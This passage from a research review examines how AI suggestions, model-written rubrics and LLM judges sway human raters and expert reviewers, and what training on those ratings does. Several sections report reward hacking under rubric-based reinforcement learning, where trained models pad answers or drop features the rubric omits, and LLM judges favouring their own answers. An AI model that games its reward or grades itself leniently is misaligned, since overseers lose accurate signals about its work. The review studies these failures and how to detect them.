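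These were errors of omission by experienced people doing familiar work. The tool's false alarms did not lead the readers into errors of commission in the same way. On 14 cases where the tool raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. Only two did so after the tool marked three areas with scores of just 10% to 35%, and these low scores may have reassured them.

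The readers may instead have become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would lower both detection and false alarms. Everyone used the AI second, so the study can't rule out an effect of repetition. If the AI caused this general change, it would still be a concern, but it would differ from overlooking only what the tool left unmarked.

### Why AI can still improve screening

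The best evidence that AI helps radiologists comes from a Swedish trial by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI helped radiologists detect cancers and determined whether one or two of them read each case. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

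This is compatible with the experiments on wrong suggestions because the trial measured the average effect of an AI that was presumably right most of the time. Suppose the AI raises detection by 12 percentage points for cancers it flags and lowers it by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, for those it misses. If the AI flags 90% of cancers, detection rises by 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 32 = 7.6 points. If it flags only 70%, detection falls by 1.2 points.

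The AI in the trial also selected which cases got a second reader. This selection can increase the number of cancers found even if no radiologist overrules a wrong suggestion. A rubric has no similar effect unless developers use it to assign raters.

For a developer who wants people to catch a model's mistakes, the cancers the AI missed matter more than the trial's average result. Model-written rubrics in RubricBench lacked many of the human-written criteria, so such rubrics may also be incomplete far more often than a good screening tool misses a cancer.

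### What does expertise protect against?

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Ten examined whether experts followed AI less than other clinicians did. Five found that they did, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, which is more useful than following all advice less often.

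Expertise seems to help most when someone can check a specific claim. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The groups were tiny, but the contrast is plausible because an expert can look at the marked vessel and recognize a harmless variation.

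Resistance can also be a disadvantage. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that experts examining the esophagus were more likely than non-experts to change a correct decision to a wrong one despite a correct AI suggestion. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. A specialist who ignores a model's rubric may therefore avoid its mistakes but also miss useful reminders.

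Professional training may offer experts little protection when they have no relevant knowledge. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each patient's outcome right after deciding whether to treat them.

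The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with anonymous internet users. The physicians' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how they treated the two groups, unlike the crowd workers' attitudes in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

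In this experiment, the labels affected what evidence the physicians collected. The physicians treated fewer patients in one group, so they had fewer chances to see that the drug worked there. Similarly, a rater who checks only what a rubric's criteria mention may never see evidence that the criteria are poor.

### Physicians with language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

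Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time (their relative AI reliance). When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time (their relative self-reliance). Physicians therefore abandoned a right answer they had already committed to in about a third of these cases.

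Physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer when they thought a cited passage supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no passage supported the model's answer. An LLM judge's written reasons might affect raters similarly, since a quotation from the response can look like proof that the response meets a criterion.

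But the experiment didn't vary the quality of the passages at random. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to change their answer. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without the model, so some of the corrections may have come from thinking again.

General training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial of physicians with such training. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of instruction worked on six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The group whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than the group whose suggestions had none. Because the comparison was with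 error-free advice, the trial can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

### Twelve experts and an AI judge of teaching videos

Of the studies with expert raters, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) comes closest to rubric scoring. It tested an LLM judge for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including factual accuracy, use of examples and suitability for a particular student.

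The researchers based the rubric on theories of learning, but the AI judge helped determine which parts the experts used. The researchers cut the rubric from 24 criteria to ten after a pilot in which the judge gave nearly all the videos top marks on several criteria, so those criteria couldn't distinguish between videos. The experts never scored the 14 excluded criteria, so nobody knows whether they would have seen differences that the judge didn't.

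In the first round, the experts scored the videos without seeing any AI output. In the second, they saw the judge's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own score. The researchers warned them in the instructions that "the assistant can be wrong", but didn't tell them that some of the judge's scores had been changed by at least two points. The researchers discarded the changes that nobody could reliably identify as wrong from the video, leaving 26 planted errors, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh.

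On the 86 combinations the researchers had left unchanged, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, and their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50.

The gain depends partly on who set the reference scores. One researcher set them after reading the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the AI's comments, so they may be biased toward the AI. Dong and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with reference scores based only on the blind scores.

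| Reference for the right score | Average error, blind | Average error, with AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, who had read the AI's comments | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Mean of the blind scores | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Median of the blind scores | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Most common blind score | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The improvement shrinks but doesn't disappear, which is mildly reassuring. However, the experts might also have moved closer to the group's view if they had scored the videos a second time without AI, and no group did this. Dong and colleagues treat the rise in alpha as separate evidence of a benefit, but a shared suggestion can increase agreement even if it is wrong.

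The AI noticed at least one real mistake that the experts had missed. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, but it happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The experts had teaching experience but evidently not enough knowledge of biology, so on this item they were closer to crowd workers than to the radiologists.

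### Noticing an error without acting on it

Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the judge's correct scores by rating their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. They flagged 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

These rates look less impressive because the experts had already scored every item. An expert who had given a video 4 for its examples could object to the judge's 1 without watching the video again. Even with that advantage, the experts let more than half of the planted errors pass.

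The experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. It's unclear how many of the 65 revisions on planted errors made the score worse. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of the revised ratings moved toward the false score and away from the right one, which would be about 11. But they compare this figure with a rate of helpful changes calculated as a share of all ratings. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 revisions made the score worse.

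The revisions were also unusually concentrated for people working independently. Where the judge was correct, all the changes fell on about 15 of 80 combinations of video and criterion. Twelve experts could have made 180 changes there, and the reported percentages imply that they made about 163, so nearly everyone changed their score on the same few items. The experts had a discussion at some point, but the paper doesn't say when. If it came before the revisions, colleagues may have persuaded them as much as the AI did.

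The study also tested only errors of commission. Every planted error was a wrong score on a criterion the experts could see. They used the same ten criteria in both rounds, so the study didn't test whether they would notice a missing one.

### Expertise, a blind score and a warning

The experts in EduPanel kept about four fifths of their scores unchanged, whereas in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of crowd workers assigned. Expertise may explain the difference, but the experts had also given a blind score first and received a warning, while the crowd workers saw the suggestions before answering. EduPanel can't separate the effects of expertise, blind scoring and the warning, because all 12 experts had all three.

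The four policy experts who checked GPT-4's topic labels had not first labeled the same interviews blind, and they agreed with GPT-4 much more than when they worked alone. This suggests that giving a blind score first accounts for some of the stability in EduPanel. People may keep an earlier score out of conviction, a wish to be consistent or reluctance to do more work, and only conviction is a sign of independent judgment. Physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, but still gave up about a third of the right answers that the model contradicted. They may have moved more than the EduPanel raters partly because their task ended with an explicit decision to keep or change the answer, while revision in EduPanel was optional.

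Expertise appears to help people reject a specific claim they know is false. A specialist who reads a criterion requiring the wrong dose will probably object. There is much less evidence that it helps them notice what a list leaves out. The screening readers who missed unmarked cancers had a median of 14 years' experience. Expertise also has to match the subject, as the mistake about meiosis shows.

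A warning probably helps the least. The only warning that clearly worked in Skitka's experiments explained the errors in detail, and it reduced only errors of commission. A developer who sends a dietitian a model-written rubric with a note to "check carefully" can therefore expect some protection against bad nutritional advice in the rubric, but mostly because of the dietitian's own knowledge. The note is unlikely to make the dietitian think of a follow-up question that the rubric should require but doesn't.

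## What happens when steered ratings are used to train or test models?

A steered rating directly affects only one verdict on one response, but developers also use ratings to decide whether to trust an LLM judge. That judge may then score a huge number of responses while a new model trains, so a gap in one rubric can change how a later model behaves.

### From a missing row to a trained model

The table follows the Lisbon rubric without its row on rest breaks.

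| Step | What happens | What becomes of rest breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Criteria | A model writes the rubric | No row mentions them |
| 2. Ratings | People score plans with the rubric | A rater who notices that a plan has none has nowhere to record it |
| 3. Validation | The developer compares an LLM judge's scores with the people's | Neither set of scores depends on breaks, so breaks cause no disagreement |
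| 4. Training | The judge's scores reward a new model | Plans earn nothing for including them |
| 5. Next round | The new model writes plans, and perhaps rubrics | They may become rarer in the plans people see |

Anyone who compares the rubric with the request before step 2 can find the omission. From step 2 on, it is hidden because the developer has only a table of scores, in which a plan with three breaks and a plan with none can look the same. Some developers use the ratings to train a reward model instead of validating a judge. The result is similar, because the reward model learns to predict scores that don't reflect breaks.

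Training can penalize a feature that the rubric leaves out. Suppose a rubric for a two-hour tour for elderly visitors gives one point per sight and doesn't mention breaks. If the tour has eight 15-minute slots, a plan with six sights and two breaks earns 6 points, while a plan with eight sights earns 8. A model trained on these scores learns to remove breaks, although nobody decided that the visitors shouldn't have them.

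No experiment seems to have covered the whole process, from a model's criteria through human ratings to a new model, so the evidence comes from studies of separate steps.

### High agreement under a shared rubric

Suppose an LLM judge scores 100 plans with the flawed rubric and passes 80. One group of raters scores the same plans with the same rubric, and another rates them blind.

| | Passed, of the judge's 80 passes | Passed, of the judge's 20 fails | Agreement with the judge | Kappa |
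|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with the same rubric | 76 | 4 | 92% | 0.75 |
| Blind raters | 40 | 4 | 56% | 0.18 |

The blind raters reject the same four judge-approved plans as the first group, plus 36 plans that give people nowhere to sit. Collecting more ratings with the rubric would only make the 92% figure more precise. Setting some plans aside as a test set wouldn't help either, because the raters would score them with the same rubric.

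Real validation studies often resemble the first row of the table. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers checked 664 rubric items that the judge had also marked during training. They agreed with the judge on 89.3% of items (kappa 0.76). In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored people's work without knowing the judge's scores or which model had helped, but they used the judge's rubrics.

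Such checks help find mistakes in how a judge applies its criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the weak model GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers during training and increasingly gave credit for criteria the answers didn't meet. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly awarded credits early in training and 65% later. A careful person with the same rubric could have caught many of those errors.

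Agreement on an overall preference is a broader test than agreement on rubric items. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best LLM judge matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The tasks differ too much to attribute the lower figure to missing criteria, but a developer who reported only agreement on rubric items would not see how often the judge and the experts disagree overall.

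Validation is even weaker if raters also see the judge's verdicts. When raters had seen GPT-4's suggested labels, its apparent F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

### The rubric as a source of agreement

Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, tested how much agreement a shared rubric creates by itself. When three LLM judges each wrote their own rubric for scoring pieces of writing, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving the judges five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) restored 62% of the total agreement, even though each judge still wrote its own criteria under them.

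In one of their cases, the judges agreed because they all failed to account for the same problem. They gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China, a business that the government had banned in 2021. When the researchers made the judges recall relevant knowledge before writing their criteria, two of them took the ban into account and the judges no longer agreed. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's to 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

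Clarifying a rubric can also raise agreement among judges without bringing their ratings closer to people's. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. Rewriting randomly chosen other parts had almost no effect, so the gain came from choosing the disputed parts. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

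*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that reasonable-looking rubric edits can shift an LLM judge's preferences on other tasks while leaving benchmark results intact, and that models trained on those preferences learn the shift.

### What training does with an incomplete rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to showing what happens at step 4. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions, with a strong model grading its answers against automatically generated rubrics. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld.

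On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include, so the problem isn't limited to model-written criteria.

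All the judges in that comparison were models, so the result doesn't show that patients or doctors would prefer the original. The link between the rubrics' one-sidedness and the decline is also only a correlation.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline but attributes much of it to how the points are added up. After a small model was trained with medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria reflecting physicians' consensus fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

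The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but grouped the criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting all the criteria in it. The consensus score after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0, which recovers about a third of the loss. When points are simply added up, a model can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water, so training can teach it to neglect the right criterion even when the rubric includes it.

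Most of the loss remained after grouping, though, and no criterion penalized answers that buried good advice under unrequested material. The original model isn't an ideal standard either, since its short, cautious answers failed most of the question-specific criteria.

### Can a second model be the independent check?

A developer who can't afford blind human ratings might ask another language model to review the results. This may catch some errors, but the second model isn't necessarily independent of the first.

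A model that reviews its own answers may favor them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to about 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

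The bias varied a lot between models, and Llama judges showed none on HealthBench. Judges favored their own answers less with rubrics than when comparing two answers directly. The HealthBench figures are less certain than the others because the reference was a vote among five models.

The first judge's score may anchor a reviewer that sees it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran 192,000 evaluations with eight models. The models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, either with no history or with a note that described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below 4. Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed.

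The note also included an attempt number, so the earlier score may not have caused the whole shift. In a closer test on one text, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same lowered score whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. This looks more like a reaction to being told that an earlier version had failed than like anchoring on the earlier score.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 222 business messages that another model had labeled incorrectly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the labels when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label and the revision note. A model that reviews another model's labels in this way would miss about half of the errors it could otherwise have corrected. These messages came from one company, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

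Judges can share errors even when they can't see each other's scores. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Each was right over 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

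A panel of judges can become more independent and still be less accurate than a smaller one. Adding five weaker models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for three frontier judges from different companies.

How well models can replace human raters also depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five models and three people scored answers to cultural questions. On task quality, models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

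### The same score for different reasons

Raters can agree on a score but disagree about what is wrong. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested how models behave under pressure, for example when a user cites experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism. To validate the LLM judge, five people rated each of 50 conversations from 1 to 5 and ticked the good and bad behaviors they saw.

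The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the people's average scores. The judge's F1 against the majority of raters was 0.69 for identifying which good behaviors had occurred, but only 0.11 for bad behaviors. People might give a conversation 2 out of 5 because the model flattered the user, while the judge gives it 2 because the model got the finances wrong. The scores would match, but a developer who fixed the fault the judge named would leave the flattery in place.

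Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the low figure may partly reflect ambiguous criteria or the rating interface. The judge had also scored only 8 of the 50 conversations as clear failures, so a few cases may have had a large influence.

People can also agree about what responses contain but disagree about how much it matters. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared responses in 21 cases chosen because people disagreed about the winner. They agreed on 92.8% of judgments about separate attributes, but only 57.6% of the time on which response was better overall. A developer who validates a judge one criterion at a time would miss that disagreement.

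### Rubric training also works, and unaided people have biases

Training with rubric rewards has improved models on many tests. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used ordinary rubric rewards to train separate models for writing, dialogue, medicine and science. Their average score across seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6 for the smaller models and from 44.0 to 50.4 for the larger ones. Several of those benchmarks also rely on rubrics or LLM judges, but the smaller science model improved from 41.1 to 44.7 on GPQA, which has fixed answers. The medical model fell from 65.2 to 62.6 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two LLM judges preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. On science, one judge nearly always chose the trained model, while the other chose the original in 90% of pairs.

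Unaided human preferences are also a flawed standard. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and how highly crowd workers rated it. The workers also overlooked more factual errors in assertive responses, and their overall ratings gave these errors little weight. A rubric with a row for factual accuracy would at least have reminded them to check. The models in that study are old, but length also swayed the lawyers in the 2026 *JudgmentBench* study.

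Other recent work also suggests that ratings can reflect things other than quality. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect what the users expected more than how the models performed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tried to predict verdicts without access to the quality that judges were supposed to assess. Among verdicts on pairs of responses, human votes from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, were the easiest to predict, which suggests that those voters relied heavily on surface features.

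Human raters also disagree with each other. On three benchmarks in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), they reached only partial consensus on 29% to 60% of items, so no LLM judge can match every rater on those items.

If a judge agrees with blind raters on only 56 of 100 Lisbon plans, it isn't necessarily wrong about the other 44, because the blind raters may have liked a confident tone or a longer plan. But someone who reads those 44 plans will soon notice that most of them have no rest breaks. Under the shared rubric, agreement is 92%, so nobody has a reason to read them.

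## Which designs keep human judgment independent?

A developer could prevent steering by never showing raters model-written guidance, but raters would then lose useful reminders and have no help with long or technical answers. They will probably need more help as models improve. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's safety strategy doesn't rely purely on human overseers, because supervising a system gets harder the further its abilities exceed theirs.

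Several designs are meant to give raters a model's help while leaving the judgment to them. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with right answers, such as fact-checking, rather than from rating with rubrics.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test, also run at Google DeepMind. Crowd workers checked whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Raters trained in fact-checking provided reference labels for the full set of 1,918 sentences.

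An AI fact-checker did the same job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the fact-checker's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted raters. The researchers concentrated on these sentences because people could still improve accuracy there.

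The study compared ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help. Eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, from search results alone to the full output, including its confidence. The last group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
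|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in that row and the fact-checker's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Search results with evidence were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw only this evidence did better when the fact-checker was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts gained more when it was right, but lost about 16 points when it was wrong. All the assisted raters had read warnings that the information could be misleading, so warnings didn't prevent this over-reliance.

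If the same gains and losses held elsewhere, adding the reasoning and verdicts would give higher average accuracy than evidence alone whenever the fact-checker was right more than about 74% of the time. But raters would still catch far fewer of its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the purpose of a human check.

For rubrics, a similar design would highlight the passages that bear on each criterion and leave the verdict to the rater. Nobody seems to have tested this. Highlights would probably help less than search results, because they add no information from outside the response. If the tool reported that it found no relevant passage, that would also amount to a verdict. And highlighting passages for the listed criteria can't reveal that a criterion is missing.

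Assistance also had a cost in time. Every form of it made raters slower, and bare search results slowed them the most.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also tested routing, in which the developer accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and asks people otherwise. Routing the 280 low-confidence sentences to unassisted raters and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when raters had search results and evidence.

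Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In a final round, assisted and unassisted raters worked during the same period, and most of the benefit of evidence disappeared, with routing reaching 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Showing these practiced raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who finds that a form of help works for new raters therefore needs to test it again once those raters have experience.

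Offering raters double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their answers right didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or reduce over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts.

Routing also leaves confident mistakes unchecked. At 87.7% accuracy, the fact-checker made about 236 errors in the full set. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that people saw, and the other 125 or so, more than half, went through without a human check.

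The problem is likely to be worse when the rubric is incomplete. If an LLM judge scores Lisbon tours without a criterion for rest breaks, the remaining criteria may be easy to check, so the judge can give a high confidence score to a plan that a person should reject for having no breaks. A developer who routes only low-confidence cases to people therefore also needs to send them a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

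### Judging first

One precaution is to have raters judge before they see the model's verdict, so they can't copy it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that this protects the first judgment but not necessarily the final one.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three fictional criminal cases. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the statements. Participants also judged the probability themselves, as high, medium or low. Half did so before they saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it, and the other half did so afterward.

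| When the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. At least 17 of the 49 people who were right at first gave up the correct answer once they saw the AI's rating.

However, of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 chose "medium". The AI mostly made people hedge, and a developer who counted only full agreement with the AI would miss that effect.

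The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. When confirming or changing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of people who had judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

People who judge before seeing the AI's ratings can also miss useful help. In the first experiment, 35.1% of people who judged first were right in both cases where the AI was correct, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen its ratings. The second experiment found no such clear difference.

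*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. In one design they had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and a comparison group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

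The simulated AI was right about 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people identified the right ingredient 49% of the time without AI, 8% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately, and 27% of the time with one of the three precautions. The precautions therefore recovered a little under half of the loss. They didn't measurably reduce overall accuracy, which was 57% with them and 56% without. Answering first didn't work significantly better than waiting or clicking.

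People found the designs with precautions more complex. On the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from them. Across all the AI designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a developer who picks a rating tool by user satisfaction may pick one that encourages over-reliance.

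Even with precautions, people in both studies who had seen wrong advice did worse than people who hadn't. The safest approach is therefore to store the blind rating and use it as the independent measure. The developer can record any later change separately, as EduPanel did when experts revised their scores after seeing an AI judge's. This requires a second round of rating for each item.

Raters could also write their own criteria before they open the model's list. These criteria can show why a rater rejected a Lisbon tour, including any concern the model left out, while a blind verdict records only the rejection. The evidence for this approach is thin, and nobody seems to have tested it with raters and rubrics. In the study of interviews about India's AI policy, the experts who worked without GPT-4's topic list often came up with more specific topics.

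Criteria that raters write before reading any responses will be incomplete, because people forget objectives they care about and revise their criteria as they read. It may help to have raters write a list, read a few responses, revise the list and only then look at the model's criteria.

### Stricter rules from forensic science

A forensic examiner who knows what a suspect's fingerprint looks like may see the same features in a smudged print from the crime scene. Under a procedure called sequential unmasking, the examiner has to analyze and document the crime scene print before seeing the suspect's. Examiners can then change their analysis as much as they like, as long as they document the changes.

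Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that this is too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't prevent it. They propose limits, such as a maximum number of changes, or a rule that examiners can add to their first analysis but not delete from it. Examiners would also record their initial confidence. If they later wanted to reverse a confident judgment, another examiner could review it blind.

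The rule against deletions would suit rubrics well. Suppose a rater writes that a Lisbon tour needs shade, then opens a model's list that mentions rest breaks but not shade. The rater could add rest breaks but couldn't drop shade just because the model hadn't mentioned it. The list would still serve as a reminder, but it could also lead the rater to add trivial criteria, so someone would still need to set the weights.

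Dror and colleagues propose this approach but do not test it in an experiment. But practice has moved in this direction. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory paid more attention to the order of analysis partly because an official inquiry had found circular reasoning in the laboratory's misidentification of a man named Mayfield.

In one experiment, irrelevant details about a case biased people's estimates equally whether they read them before or after using a standard scoring tool. The participants were 308 lay people who estimated a fictional offender's risk of committing another crime. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) discuss this earlier study of theirs in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

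Critics objected that irrelevant information shouldn't appear at all, and that the researchers had told participants the tool's correct score, which doesn't happen in practice. Oberlader and Verschuere still consider the wider approach promising and note that they tested only the order of information, not other parts such as documenting changes. The result is a reason for rating tools to hide irrelevant information, such as the name of the model that wrote a response, instead of just showing it later.

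The review *Decision-making at the crime scene* finds it unclear how investigators could apply an expanded version of sequential unmasking at a crime scene. The method should be easier to apply in a rating tool, where software controls what raters see and when.

### What should the form ask?

A rating form can also let raters record judgments that the rubric doesn't allow for. The simplest way is to ask for a verdict on the whole response, with a question such as "Would you give this plan to an 80-year-old visitor?" Raters should answer it before they see the criteria, because reading the criteria may change their overall opinion.

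The developer can then look for plans that score well on the rubric but get a "no" overall. If raters reject 30 out of 100 high-scoring Lisbon tours, reading those 30 should soon reveal the missing rest breaks. Overall judgments have faults too. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, length affected the lawyers' judgments. A rater who has already said "no" may also mark individual criteria down to match that verdict.

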